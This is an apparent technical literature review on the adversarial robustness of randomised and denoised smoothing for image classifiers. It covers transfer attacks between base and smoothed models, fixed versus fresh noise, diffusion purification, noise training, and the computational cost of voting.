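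More noise improved transfer only up to a point, about 15 brightness levels for one source network and 20 for another. Too little noise leaves the fine detail in place, while too much makes the average cover a region too wide to be a good guide to the image itself.

*Direction-Aggregated Attack for Transferable Adversarial Examples* uses a similar method. At each step, the attacker computes gradients at 30 noisy copies of the image, keeps only the sign of each pixel's gradient, and adds the signs together. Without the sign operation, this would estimate the gradient of the loss averaged over Gaussian noise, so the attack is closer to the "average loss" attack of Cohen and colleagues than to SmoothAdv.

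With Inception-v3 as the source, this averaging raised an iterative attack's success rate from 20.7% to 44.0% against Inception-v4, from 15.3% to 34.3% against a ResNet-101, and from 2.9% to 12.4% against one adversarially trained network. The noise level was 0.05, and using more than about 30 noisy copies brought little further benefit.

In *The Ultimate Combo*, Yun, Weingarten and colleagues (2024) offer a theoretical explanation for such gains. They prove that averaging the loss gradient over Gaussian noise limits how fast the averaged gradient can change as the image changes, and that more noise lowers the limit. They give a limit proportional to 1/σ², but the integral in their proof comes to I√(2/π)/σ, where I is the maximum rate at which the loss can change, so doubling the noise halves the limit rather than quartering it. They expect a steadier gradient to depend less on the source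 model's peculiarities, but the theorem does not address how similar the source and target models are.

Their experiments also show that Gaussian noise is only one of several ways to improve transfer. They tested 46 new kinds of image transformation alongside earlier ones. Among four earlier attacks, one that combined uniform noise with other transformations had the highest success rate against normally trained networks (85.0%) but the lowest against adversarially trained ones (65.4%). A combination of 33 transformations reached 92.6% and 91.8%, respectively.

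### Tests on a network and its own smoothed version

Salman, Yang and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on whether adversarial examples for a base classifier fool the smoothed classifier built from the same weights. Their PGD examples for the base classifier fooled the smoothed classifier more often than SmoothAdv examples made with one noise draw, but less often than those made with many. The base classifier's gradient without noise therefore seems to partly match the smoothed classifier's gradient, at least for these networks. But an attacker who used only examples made for the base classifier would have overestimated the smoothed classifier's robustness.

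Some of the base model's adversarial examples transfer better than others. In *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples*, Dimitrov, Singh and colleagues (2020) look for examples that have many other adversarial examples around them. They collect successful attacks on the base network, fit a box around them, and shrink the box until a verifier proves that the network gives the wrong class everywhere inside it. A verifier is a program that bounds the network's outputs over a whole region. On CIFAR-10, some of these boxes contain about 10⁵⁷³ images.

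Dimitrov and colleagues report that these examples were significantly more effective against randomised smoothing than the individual attacks they used to build the boxes. They measured an example's strength by the radius around it within which the vote is certified to keep returning the wrong class. The result fits the idea that examples that depend on fine detail transfer badly to the vote.

However, the box probably does not contain the noisy copies. If the count refers to images with whole brightness levels, a box of 10⁵⁷³ images averages only about 1.5 levels for each of the 3,072 pixel values, whereas noise with σ = 0.25 has a standard deviation of 64 levels. The box may help locate points well inside a wider region of the wrong class.

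#### Attacking the base alone, then the whole system

*Variational Randomized Smoothing for Sample-Wise Adversarial Robustness* (Hase, Wang and colleagues, 2024) shows how misleading it can be to test with adversarial examples made against the base model. Its system adds a second network, the selector, which chooses the noise level for each image. The base classifier is a small CIFAR-10 network trained with noise, and the vote uses 1,000 noisy passes.

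The weaker attack ran 200 steps of PGD against only the base classifier, then submitted the resulting examples to the complete system. With suitable settings, the system was more robust than ordinary smoothing with a fixed noise level. The stronger attack also used information about the smoothing and the selector, and it significantly reduced the system's accuracy at budgets of 0.1 and 0.3.

Hase and colleagues blame the selector for the fall in accuracy. It had no defence of its own, so the attacker could push it towards a noise level that worked badly. A weakness in the vote therefore doesn't explain the whole fall. They then protected the selector by running it on many noisy copies of the input and taking the median of its choices. Accuracy fell less, especially at the larger budget, and the protected system remained more accurate under attack than fixed-noise smoothing.

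The experiment therefore shows that robustness to adversarial examples made against the base model did not carry over to an attack on the whole system. It does not measure how much harder it is to fool a fixed-noise vote by transfer than by direct attack. Measuring that would require running both attacks on the fixed-noise classifier with the same budget and number of steps. Hase and colleagues show their results only as curves, and they used 500 steps for some of the stronger attacks.

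#### A third model as the source

*Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* compares a base model with its smoothed version, using adversarial examples made for a third model, the decision-tree model XGBoost, rather than for either of them. In this test, the smoothed version takes a vote over only 20 noisy copies of each input, and the defender adds noise only to the features that an attacker can control directly.

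The attacks succeeded less often against the smoothed classifier's vote, by a stated average of 7.5 percentage points on one dataset and 3.6 on the other. But the paper's table lists reductions of 7.4 and 10.5 points for the first dataset, which average about 9, so the 7.5 figure may be a mistake.

The reductions are large in relative terms. In one case, they imply that the attack's success rate fell from 16.0% to 8.6%. But the attack was weak to begin with, since it fooled the base model on fewer than one in five of the samples the model had classified correctly. The noise may have undone examples that were only just across the base model's decision boundary, and a direct attack could push examples further across it.

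#### From smoothed to base

*Direction-Aggregated Attack for Transferable Adversarial Examples* provides the best evidence for transfer back to a clean pass, though it reports the result for another purpose. Examples made with averaged gradients fooled the source network's clean pass on 99.8% of 1,000 images, compared with 99.9% for the ordinary iterative attack. When each attack took only one step, averaging raised success on the clean pass from 67.1% to 87.6%. A single large step moves the image far from where the attacker computed the gradient, so averaging over nearby points probably gives a better direction.

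These figures support the prediction that examples following the smoothed direction also fool the base model. However, the ℓ∞ budget was 16/255, which on a 224×224 colour image allows an ℓ2 change of up to about 24, far more than most smoothing experiments allow. The experiment also did not test whether the examples fooled a vote, so they may not all have been adversarial examples for the smoothed model.

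Averaging can also weaken an attack on the source model. When Inception-ResNet-v2 was the source, averaged attacks combined with other transformations fooled its clean pass on about 95% of images, 4 to 5 percentage points fewer than with a competing method.

Only the DINOv2 experiments of Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues include a diffusion denoiser, and they test transfer between the standard classifier and a noisy pass. Transfer at low noise was asymmetric, as expected. Examples made through the denoiser always fooled the standard classifier, but only about half of those made for the standard classifier fooled the noisy pass.

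At high noise, attacks barely transferred in either direction. This does not fit the idea that smoothing leads the attacker towards a shared weakness. But the attack used only one noise draw per step and had a limited effect even on its intended target. The classifier may also rely on different features after such heavy noise and denoising. A test with many draws per step would help separate these explanations.

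### What has been tested

Each row of the table below gives the model the attacker made the examples for, and each column gives the model they were tested on. "None found" means that a short search turned up no study, though someone may have run the experiment.

| Examples made for | Standard classifier | Clean pass | Noisy pass | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard classifier | Direct attack | None found | Belousov and colleagues: about half transferred at low noise, almost none at high noise | Yun and colleagues: 33 transformations beat earlier attacks; different networks |
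| Clean pass | None found | Direct attack | None found | Salman, Yang and colleagues: weaker than SmoothAdv with many noise draws |
| Noisy pass | Belousov and colleagues: all transferred at low noise, almost none at high noise | None found | Direct attack | Salman, Yang and colleagues: examples from one noise draw were weaker than clean-pass examples |
| Vote | None found | *Direction-Aggregated Attack for Transferable Adversarial Examples*: 99.8%, not checked on a vote | None found | Direct attack |

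Six of the twelve transfer cells are empty. They cover transfer between the standard classifier and the clean pass in both directions, between the clean pass and the noisy pass in both directions, and from the vote to either the standard classifier or a noisy pass. Wu and colleagues offer indirect evidence on transfer from a clean pass to a noisy one. They found that adding Gaussian noise restored the right answer much less often for averaged-gradient examples than for ordinary ones, but they made the examples on one network and tested them on another.

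Only two of the table's filled cells involve a denoiser, both from Belousov and colleagues. The table therefore contains no measurement, in either direction, of transfer between a clean pass and a vote over the same denoised base classifier.

### How to read one-way transfer

If examples made for the vote fool the clean pass, but examples made for the clean pass don't fool the vote, that alone does not show that the vote is more robust. Examples can also transfer much more often in one direction between ordinary networks that don't use smoothing. In tests by Wu and colleagues, 58.7% of examples made for DenseNet-121 fooled VGG-13, but only 15.9% of those made for VGG-13 fooled DenseNet-121. They point out that similar decision boundaries cannot fully explain transfer, because similarity is the same in both directions.

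Errors that occur without an attack can also look like transfer. In tests by Carlini and colleagues, a noisy pass at σ = 1.0 misclassified about 49% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images, so a tester who counted every error as a success for the attacker would report a transfer rate of about 49% even if the attack had no effect. Testers should use only images that both models classify correctly before the attack, and should repeat the noisy passes to measure how often each image is misclassified by chance.

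Transfer also depends on how far each attack moves the image. An example that barely crosses the clean pass's boundary may fail against the vote, even if a slightly larger change in the same direction would succeed. A fair test of transfer therefore gives both attacks the same budget and lets them keep increasing the loss after they succeed.

A failed transfer from the base model does not show that the smoothed classifier is robust. Suppose both models classify the same 100 images correctly. Attacking the base model without added noise fools it on 95 images, and 20 of those altered images also fool the smoothed classifier, which therefore appears to withstand the attack on 80 images. Attacking the smoothed classifier directly with the same budget fools it on 60 images, and 50 of those altered images also fool the base model without added noise.

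In this example, 21% of the adversarial examples made for the clean pass also fool the vote, and 83% of those made for the vote also fool the clean pass. The 21% rate shows only that most of the examples made for the clean pass were poor attacks on the vote. Although the vote resists about 80% of those examples, its accuracy under the strongest attack is at most 40%. The clean pass's accuracy under the strongest attack is at most 5%, so the vote may well be more robust here, but the evidence for this comes from the direct attacks rather than the transfer rates.

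A successful transfer is more informative than a failed one, because every altered image that fools the smoothed classifier's vote lowers the upper bound on the classifier's robust accuracy, whichever model the attacker used to make the image.

The protection from poor transfer also depends on what the attacker can obtain. If the attacker has only the standard classifier, many of the adversarial examples made with it may fail to fool the smoothed classifier. But off-the-shelf denoised smoothing can use a publicly available denoiser and classifier. An attacker who knows which ones the defender chose can download both, estimate the noise level and attack a copy of the smoothed classifier directly.

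## Does the robustness come from the denoiser, the noise training or the vote?

A smoothed classifier might be hard to fool because an attacker who downloads the denoiser and the classifier still cannot predict which noise the defender will draw. The robustness could also come from taking a vote over many noisy passes, from training the classifier on noisy images, or from the denoiser. Published experiments suggest that unpredictable noise adds little to a vote, and that a denoiser gives some protection even without one. They do not measure how much the vote adds to a denoised model under attack.

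### Fixing the noise

Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, tested the effect of unpredictable noise by making the noise predictable. They reset the random seed before every prediction, so the model added the same noise to every input, and the attacker knew that noise. They then ran PGD on the random and fixed versions of a noise-trained CIFAR-10 classifier, varying the number of noisy copies in the vote.

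With about five or more copies, the two versions had the same accuracy under attack. Lucas and colleagues conclude that the robustness comes from combining predictions at several points around the image, not from the attacker's ignorance of the noise. Adding copies beyond five could still raise the accuracy of both versions equally.

The match is surprising because, as Lucas and colleagues point out, the version with fixed noise should in principle be easier to attack. Fixing the noise removes the certificate, which depends on the share of all possible noisy copies that receive each label. An attacker who knows which five copies the defender will use only has to change the answers on three of them.

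The two versions may have given similar results because the attack was too weak to exploit the known noise. The test used the attack that Cohen and colleagues had described. Salman, Yang and colleagues report that attacks of that kind were ineffective against votes. SmoothAdv would be a better test, because an attacker who knows the defender's noisy copies can compute the gradient on exactly those copies, with no sampling error.

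Attacks on other random defences support the same conclusion. In *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* (2022), Gao, Shumailov and colleagues attacked five of these defences using one noise draw per step, whereas earlier attacks had averaged gradients over 10 to 1,000 draws. With suitable step sizes, the new attacks succeeded on 96% to 100% of images, because many small steps also average over the noise. Randomised smoothing at σ = 0.5 was harder to attack. A targeted attack succeeded on 40.3% of images with 100 steps of ten draws each, and on 34.8% with 1,000 steps of one draw each. Strong noise therefore makes the attacker's search less efficient, but the attacker can recover some of the loss by averaging over several draws per step.

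### Repeated tries

Fresh noise can help an attacker who submits the same image many times and needs only one wrong answer. If a model is right with probability p on each try, it is right on all k tries with probability pᵏ.

Suppose the right class wins 60% of the noisy passes on an image. A vote over 100 passes then returns the right class about 97% of the time. The chance that it does so ten times in a row is 76%, and 100 times in a row about 6%. A vote over 1,000 passes on the same image would be wrong less than once in a billion tries. Repeated tries are therefore mainly a danger for small votes and for images where the vote is nearly tied, although an attacker can alter an image to bring it close to a tie.

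Lucas and colleagues measured this effect by running 100,000 noisy passes on each CIFAR-10 test image and grouping the passes into votes of various sizes. They appear to have used unaltered images, so the attacker in this test only waits for a chance error. The random version did worse than the fixed version at every vote size, including the 100 copies that Cohen and colleagues used.

Fixed noise helps on average over many images, but not on every image. If a model is right 95% of the time on each of 100 images, a version with fixed noise classifies about 95 of them correctly however many times the attacker submits them, while a version with random noise classifies about 36 correctly on all of 20 tries. But the fixed version gets the other five wrong every time. An attacker could also make tiny changes to an image between tries, which might change a close vote even with fixed noise. Lucas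 and colleagues considered only an attacker who resubmits the same input.

They also returned the most common class however close the vote was. Abstaining on close votes reduces how often the returned class differs from the ideal vote's. The prediction procedure of Cohen and colleagues can limit this failure rate to 0.1% per try. The chance of at least one failure is then at most 9.5% over 100 tries, but up to 63% over 1,000. A defender who expects 1,000 tries and wants to keep the total risk at 0.1% needs a failure rate of about one in a million per try, which means more abstentions or more noisy passes.

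Fixed noise also makes a model easier to test. Lucas and colleagues propose choosing one to six directions, trying a grid of changes along them, and comparing the results with PGD restricted to the same directions. If the grid finds adversarial examples for images where PGD finds none, the gradients are probably misleading. On an undefended network, PGD with ten restarts found an adversarial example for every image where any method succeeded. On a defence already known to mask gradients, PGD with 20 restarts found one for 91% of such images, and the grid for 95%. Searching six directions with nine values each can take 531,441 predictions per image, so this test would take a lot of computation for a large vote.

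### Training on noise

Cohen and colleagues compared a vote by a noise-trained network with an undefended network, which doesn't show how the noise-trained network would do without the vote. In *Analyzing Accuracy Loss in Randomized Smoothing Defenses*, Gao, Rosenberg and colleagues (2020) compared noise-trained networks with and without the vote on four image benchmarks, including CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They used PGD to attack the networks on a pass without noise, and 20 steps of SmoothAdv to attack votes over 10,000 noisy passes.

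The clean pass was about as robust as the vote, especially at low noise levels. In some settings the two accuracy curves almost overlapped at either low or high noise levels. This suggests that much of the robustness that people attribute to smoothing comes from noise training. Without noise training, the vote's accuracy fell sharply at noise levels that a noise-trained network could still handle.

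The agreement at low noise is weaker evidence than it looks, because the vote and the clean pass are the same model when there is no noise, so their curves must start together. The comparison is more informative at the middle noise levels used for certification. The attacks also differ in strength. PGD on a clean pass uses exact gradients, while SmoothAdv can be weak if it averages over few noise draws. If the attack on the vote was weaker, the vote's true advantage is smaller than the curves suggest. None of these networks had a denoiser.

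Noise training can also limit how well a classifier fits its training data. Gao, Rosenberg and colleagues proved, in a simplified model of training, that above some noise level a classifier can no longer fit every possible labelling of its training images. If an image is surrounded by images of another class, the classifier gives it their label once the noise is large enough to mix them. They tested the idea by giving random labels to MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits. A network trained without noise memorised all the labels, but accuracy on the training images fell steadily as they increased the training noise.

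Pal and Sulam (2023) proved in *Understanding Noise-Augmented Training for Randomized Smoothing* that noise training can make the vote less accurate if the separate regions belonging to a class lie far apart.

Noise training can make a voting classifier get more of the original inputs wrong, as a one-dimensional example shows. Suppose class 1 occupies the interval from −1 to 1, class 0 occupies everything else, and inputs are evenly spread. With noise of σ = 1, an input at the edge of the interval lands inside it only 47.7% of the time, so a vote assigns that input to class 0. Voting shrinks the region classified as class 1 to about ±0.93. Training on equally noisy inputs shrinks it to ±0.93 before any vote, and voting then shrinks it again to about ±0.83.

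If several regions of the same class lie close together, noise added to an image in one region can move it into another, and noise training can compensate for some of the errors that voting introduces. Pal and Sulam think that real images are arranged this way, because training with some noise always helped in their experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The best amount of training noise often differed from the amount used in the vote. They measured errors only on unaltered images, so their results explain why noise training makes votes more accurate but don't show how much it helps against an attack.

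### A denoiser without a vote

Diffusion purification shows what a denoiser can do without a vote. The best-known system, DiffPure (2022), adds noise to an image, removes it over many diffusion steps, and classifies the result once. It uses more denoising steps than a denoised base classifier, and its sampler can add fresh noise during them.

The first evaluations overstated its robustness. The table gives accuracies under attack on CIFAR-10. The first four rows are figures that Liu and Wei cite from other work.

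| Evaluation | Noise | Attack | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original DiffPure evaluation | Fresh | AutoAttack with estimated gradients | 70.64 |
| Re-evaluation | Fresh | PGD with EOT and full gradients | 46.84 |
| Another re-evaluation | Fresh | Not stated | 45.83 |
| Re-evaluation with known noise | Fixed | White-box attack on the fixed model | 16.8 |
| Lucas and colleagues | Fresh | Auto-PGD | 88 |
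| Lucas and colleagues | Fixed | Auto-PGD | 67 |
| Liu and Wei | Fresh | PGD | 71.9 |
| Liu and Wei | Fresh | PGD with EOT | 59.3 |
| Liu and Wei | Fixed | PGD | 23.7 |

The rows do not all use the same settings, so small differences mean little. But accuracy falls whenever the attacker gets better gradients or knows the noise. Liu and Wei used an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, and the model got about 86% right without an attack. On ImageNet, with a budget of 4/255, accuracy was 63.7% with fresh noise and 29.5% with fixed noise. That attack approximated the denoiser in the backward pass, so a stronger one might push accuracy below 29.5%.

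Lucas and colleagues drew a more favourable conclusion, attributing most of the robustness to the denoising because the fixed version kept 67% out of 88%. Their attack was probably weaker, which would explain the gap between their 67% and Liu and Wei's 23.7%. They used the published DiffPure code and describe the initial noise as the only random part of the system. Liu and Wei also fixed the noise that the sampler adds during denoising. If that noise still varied in the earlier test by Lucas and colleagues, the attacker did not face a fully fixed model.

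Another result from Lucas and colleagues also suggests that the attack was weak. When the defence alternated between two known noise patterns, accuracy rose from 67% to 83%, and with three patterns, accuracy matched that of the fully random version. An attacker could average the gradients over all three known patterns, so most of the gain probably came from using an attack that did not do this.

Some protection remains when the attacker knows everything. The 23.7% figure involves no vote and no noise unknown to the attacker, so it is the clearest measurement of what diffusion denoising alone contributes, although it is only an upper bound.

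Deterministic image compression gives similar evidence. In *Keep It Real*, Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) put learned compression models in front of ImageNet classifiers and attacked the combination. The compression models discard detail and then reconstruct the image without adding random noise. At an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, a ResNet-50 behind one compression model had 16.3% accuracy, which rose to 34.5% when the same model filled in more realistic detail. With ordinary JPEG compression, accuracy was only 5.2%.

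Räber and colleagues argue that realistic reconstructions are inherently harder to attack. Their attacks generally used only ten steps of PGD, so longer attacks might reduce the measured robustness. Even so, the results show that cleaning an image can make it harder to attack, even when the process involves no randomness.

### How a denoiser protects the classifier

Liu and Wei found that purification moves images further from the original, and a structural measure of visual similarity also fell, from 0.965 to 0.796. The denoiser therefore does not simply remove the attacker's changes and recover the original image.

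They attribute the protection to compression. With the noise fixed, the diffusion model moved a neighbourhood of similar images to almost the same place. Images that started about 1.0 from the centre of the neighbourhood ended 0.24 from its new centre. The new centre may be some distance from the original image, but the attacker has less room to move around that centre.

The same thing can happen in one denoising step. A small change v to the image changes the output by about v − σJv, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the noise estimate. The denoiser compresses the change if v − σJv is shorter than v. But J depends on the image the denoiser receives, so a denoiser that strongly compresses changes in noisy passes may not do so in a clean pass.

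Liu and Wei measured compression with random changes of about the same size as the attack. A compression rate of 0.2 means a change comes out one fifth as long. The table gives this rate and the accuracy under PGD with fixed noise on CIFAR-10. DDPM, the standard sampler, adds noise at every step, while DDIM adds none along the way. The σ values assume the usual noise schedule and pixel values from 0 to 1.

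| Timestep (approximate σ) | DDPM: rate / accuracy | Reverse process only: rate / accuracy | DDIM: rate / accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (0.02) | 0.55 / 0.1% | 0.46 / 0.6% | 0.64 / 0.1% |
| 50 (0.09) | 0.30 / 8.6% | 0.25 / 18.5% | 0.36 / 2.2% |
| 100 (0.17) | 0.23 / 23.7% | 0.20 / 34.9% | 0.28 / 10.9% |
| 150 (0.26) | 0.20 / 35.3% | 0.18 / 43.0% | 0.24 / 15.6% |

All three methods are more accurate under attack when compression is stronger. At timestep 10 the denoiser gives almost no protection, which fits Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues' finding that the low-noise defence they tested failed completely. The noise at timestep 150 is close to the σ = 0.25 that many smoothing experiments use.

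These figures also complicate the claim that more randomness means more robustness. In *Random Sampling for Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2024) varied how much of the noise in each denoising step was new. Accuracy under PGD with EOT rose continuously as they increased that share, and they based their defence on this result.

DDPM beats DDIM in the table even though the attacker knows the noise, so unpredictability may not be the cause. A sampler that adds more noise may also compress images more. Zhang and colleagues could separate the two effects by attacking each sampler with its noise fixed. Any advantage that disappeared would have come from the attacker not knowing the noise.

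### Why denoisers misjudge the noise

A denoiser's compression has to be weighed against the errors in its estimate of the added noise. In the CIFAR-10 test by Hedayatnia and colleagues, the visual difference between the denoised images and the originals, as measured by LPIPS, increased with σ.

Better training cannot remove this problem completely. A diffusion model is trained to minimise squared error, so its best output is the average of all the clean images that could have produced the noisy one. If noise hides whether an animal's ears are pointed or round, the average has blurred ears that match neither. Even a perfect denoiser of this kind gives the classifier images unlike the ones it was trained on.

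Hedayatnia and colleagues say that training the denoiser to preserve the classifier's answer might help more, but that retraining a diffusion model takes too much computation, so they train the classifier instead. Their small ImageNet comparison, which keeps the denoising and voting unchanged, suggests that training the classifier adds roughly 12 points of certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5.

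### What averaging could add

Liu and Wei also give a reason to expect that a vote would help a denoised model, although they did not test a vote. When they tailored attacks to one fixed noise draw and tested them on another, the CIFAR-10 model still classified 77.4% of images correctly.

Suppose that the decision boundaries are flat and that each noise draw has one direction in which the image is easiest to attack. Suppose also that any two of these directions have a cosine similarity of 0.08, the average that Liu and Wei measured between attacks. The direction that works equally well against many draws then has a similarity of about √0.08, or 0.28, with each draw's easiest direction. Fooling all the draws at once would therefore take a change about 3.5 times as long as fooling a single known draw, even if the attacker knew all the noise in advance. This fits the explanation Lucas and colleagues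 give for their own results.

The real advantage may be much smaller. An image can have many adversarial directions, and two attacks may differ only because each found a different one. In that case, a direction that works against most noise draws might require little extra change to the image. The calculation also uses results from a multi-step sampler, and attacks on a one-step denoiser may be more similar across draws.

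### Does learning to ignore the noise remove the protection?

Gao, Shumailov and colleagues argue that random preprocessing has a built-in conflict. The classifier has to learn to ignore the random changes to stay accurate, but if it gives the same answer with and without them, they don't hinder an attack.

They prove this for a one-dimensional problem. Inputs from two classes follow normal distributions centred on −1 and 1, each with standard deviation 1, and the undefended classifier uses the sign of the input. The defence adds a random number with mean 1. The designer can retrain the classifier to allow for this shift, then take a majority vote. The table shows the results of their formulas for a budget of 0.5 and added noise with standard deviation 1.

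| Version | Right without attack (%) | Right under attack (%) | Right answers that survive the attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 84.1 | 69.1 | 82.2 |
| Random shift, classifier unchanged | 71.1 | 60.9 | 85.7 |
| Random shift, classifier retrained | 76.0 | 63.8 | 83.9 |
| Retrained, with a large vote | 84.1 | 69.1 | 82.2 |

Gao, Shumailov and colleagues measure robustness by the last column. By that measure, the random shift helps at first, retraining removes some of the benefit, and the vote removes the rest. But under attack, the random versions classify a smaller share of all inputs correctly than the undefended classifier does. The protection in this example was only apparent, because the noise had already caused errors on many of the inputs that an attack would have changed.

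In this example, the vote also recovers the undefended classifier exactly, because the decision boundary is a single point, the one-dimensional version of a flat boundary. A neural network's boundary is curved, and smoothing can move it, so the example does not show that a vote over a network adds nothing.

Training a classifier to ignore the noise increases the certified radius of its vote. If training raises the right class's share of noisy passes from 80% to 99% at σ = 0.5, the radius rises from 0.42 to 1.16. No useful classifier can ignore Gaussian noise completely, since the noise could in principle turn any image into any other. But if a classifier's answer on a clean pass matches the vote throughout the region around an image, the vote adds little there because the classifier is already robust.

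The certificate also holds when the attacker knows everything except the particular noise draws, and the ideal vote does not depend on those draws. Gao, Shumailov and colleagues acknowledge that randomised smoothing remains effective for certifying a decision.

Their experiments on smoothing used ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, with votes of 500 noisy passes and an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The results do not contradict the certificate, because on a 224×224 image that budget allows an ℓ2 change of about 12, while a vote of 500 at σ = 0.5 cannot certify a radius above about 1.1. Fine-tuning the network on noisy images made it more accurate but also made attacks succeed more often. Before fine-tuning, noise alone caused many errors, and the reported success rates exclude those images.

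### The missing experiment

The published comparisons each isolate part of a denoised smoothing system, but they use different models and attacks.

| Change to the system | Best available evidence | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|
| Add a denoiser before voting | Salman and colleagues: accuracy without an attack rose from 12% to as much as 60% on ImageNet | The same comparison under a strong attack |
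| Train the classifier on noise before voting | Salman and colleagues: 12% without this training, 70% with it | The same comparison under a strong attack |
| Denoise once, with noise the attacker knows | Liu and Wei: 23.7% under attack on CIFAR-10 | A one-step denoiser |
| Replace fixed noise with fresh noise in a vote | Lucas and colleagues: no difference from about five copies | SmoothAdv, and a model with a denoiser |
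| Replace a clean pass with a vote | Gao, Rosenberg and colleagues: similar robustness, especially at low noise | Equally strong attacks, and a model with a denoiser |

None of these studies attacks a one-step denoiser and a standard classifier with and without a vote while keeping everything else the same. Such an experiment could test a clean pass, a single pass with known noise, votes over 5 and 100 copies with known noise, and a vote over 100 copies with fresh noise. Each setup would need a full-gradient attack with the same ℓ2 budget on the same images.

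Comparing the single noisy pass with the votes with known noise would measure the effect of averaging. Comparing known with fresh noise in a vote of 100 would measure the effect of the noise being unpredictable. Repeating the tests with a noise-trained classifier in place of the denoiser and standard classifier would show whether the denoiser gives more protection than noise training.

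## Do the extra passes buy robustness?

A vote over N noisy passes takes N times as much computation as one pass through the same denoiser and classifier. Fairly few passes are enough to choose a class. Proving that the choice is stable takes far more passes, but the extra ones do not change the answer.

### Passes to predict and passes to certify

Carlini and colleagues give 10 noisy passes as typical for predicting a class and 100,000 for certifying a radius. Ten passes only allow a plain majority vote, because the binomial test needs at least 11. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, use 50 passes to predict and 1,950 to certify.

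Carlini and colleagues report that denoising and classifying takes 1.5 seconds per ImageNet image on an A100 GPU, with 32 images in a batch. On CIFAR-10, their system processes 825 images a second. The table shows the time per image at those speeds.

| Purpose | Noisy passes | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single pass | 1 | 1.5 seconds | 0.001 seconds |
| Smallest vote that can pass the test | 11 | 17 seconds | 0.01 seconds |
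| Ordinary vote | 100 | 2.5 minutes | 0.1 seconds |
| Usual ImageNet certificate | 10,000 | 4.2 hours | 12 seconds |
| Usual CIFAR-10 certificate | 100,000 | 42 hours | 2 minutes |

The ImageNet column may be 32 times too high, because 1.5 seconds may be the time for a whole batch rather than a single pass. In that case, 10,000 passes take about 8 minutes. Carlini and colleagues certified 1,000 ImageNet images at each of three noise levels, which would have taken 12,500 GPU-hours at 1.5 seconds per pass and about 390 at 1.5 seconds per batch. The batch time seems more likely, but even 8 minutes per image is too slow for most uses.

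A developer can certify a sample of test images once to estimate the smoothed classifier's certified accuracy, then run only the prediction vote in the deployed system. Each prediction takes at most a hundredth of the computation that certification needs, but users get no certified radius for the images they submit.

### What a larger vote can change

Suppose there are two classes and each noisy pass on an image is right with probability 0.6. A majority vote over five passes is right if at least three of them are right, which happens 68% of the time. If an attack lowers each pass's probability of being right to 0.4, the vote is right only 32% of the time.

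| Passes in the vote | Vote is right if each pass is right 60% of the time | Vote is right if each pass is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 5 | 68% | 32% |
| 25 | 85% | 15% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |
| 1,001 | Over 99.9% | Under 0.1% |

Adding passes makes the vote more likely to return the ideal smoothed classifier's answer, whether that answer is right or wrong. No number of passes can make the vote more robust than the ideal smoothed classifier. This also holds with more than two classes, where the right class can win with fewer than half the passes.

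The vote gets close to that limit quickly. To be right 99% of the time, a vote of 100 passes needs the right class to win about 62% of noisy passes, while a vote of 10,000 needs about 51.2%. If the base classifier's decision boundary is flat, images with these shares are 0.30σ and 0.03σ from the ideal vote's boundary, or about 0.07 and 0.007 at σ = 0.25. Taking 100 times as many passes therefore lets the vote withstand a change only about 0.07 longer, compared with a common ℓ2 budget of 0.5.

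More passes help a certificate for longer, because they reduce the uncertainty in the defender's estimate of how often the right class wins. Suppose the right class has an 80% chance of winning each noisy pass, which gives a true radius of 0.84σ. If it also wins 80% of the sampled passes, the defender can certify about 0.70σ with 1,000 passes, 0.80σ with 10,000 and 0.83σ with 100,000. The extra passes let the defender prove more of the smoothed classifier's robustness without making it more robust.

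### Voting on top of adversarial training

Nemcovsky, Zheltonozhskii and colleagues (2019) make the best case for voting as a practical defence in *Smoothed Inference for Improving Adversarial Robustness*. They started with networks that adversarial training had already made fairly robust, then took a vote over many random passes. They were interested in accuracy under attack rather than certificates.

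Most of their networks also have random noise in the weights, so two passes on the same image can differ even if the defender adds no noise to it. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracies under PGD with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. TRADES and MART are refinements of adversarial training.

| System | Passes | No attack (%) | Attacked (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **ResNet-20, 7 attack steps** | | | |
| Ordinary adversarial training | 1 | 83.8 | 39.1 |
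| Adversarial training with noisy weights | 1 | 78.5 | 48.8 |
| The same, no noise on the image | 512 | 84.6 | 52.8 |
| The same, image noise of σ = 0.24 | 512 | 81.4 | 55.9 |
| Trained on a longer attack, image noise of σ = 0.01 | 512 | 78.1 | 60.1 |
| **Wide-ResNet-34, 10 attack steps** | | | |
| TRADES | 1 | 84.9 | 56.5 |
| MART | 1 | 83.6 | 57.3 |
| TRADES with noisy weights, image noise of σ = 0.17 | 64 | 85.7 | 56.8 |

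The abstract reports 60.4% accuracy under attack, 11.7 points above earlier work, but the main comparison gives 60.06%, 11.2 points above the best earlier result. Voting accounts for only part of that gain, because the best system was also trained on a stronger attack, with 56 steps. With the original training, voting raises accuracy by about 7 points, from 48.8% to 55.9%.

The best system adds image noise with a standard deviation of only 2.5 brightness levels, so its vote averages mostly over random weights, whereas randomised smoothing averages over noisy copies of the image. The result supports combining several predictions, but it is weaker evidence about the Gaussian noise that a smoothed classifier's certificate depends on.

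On the larger network, a vote over 64 passes was about as robust as one pass through a network trained with MART. The vote was 2 points more accurate without an attack and half a point less accurate under attack.

#### Was the attack adaptive?

The main attack was partly adaptive. It used the network's gradients, but took just 7 or 10 steps and did not average over several noise draws at each step. Nemcovsky and colleagues also tried two attacks that average over 8 draws per step, on a network with σ = 0.24. Voting still improved accuracy under both, but 8 draws may be too few, since SmoothAdv needed about 128 to reach full strength.

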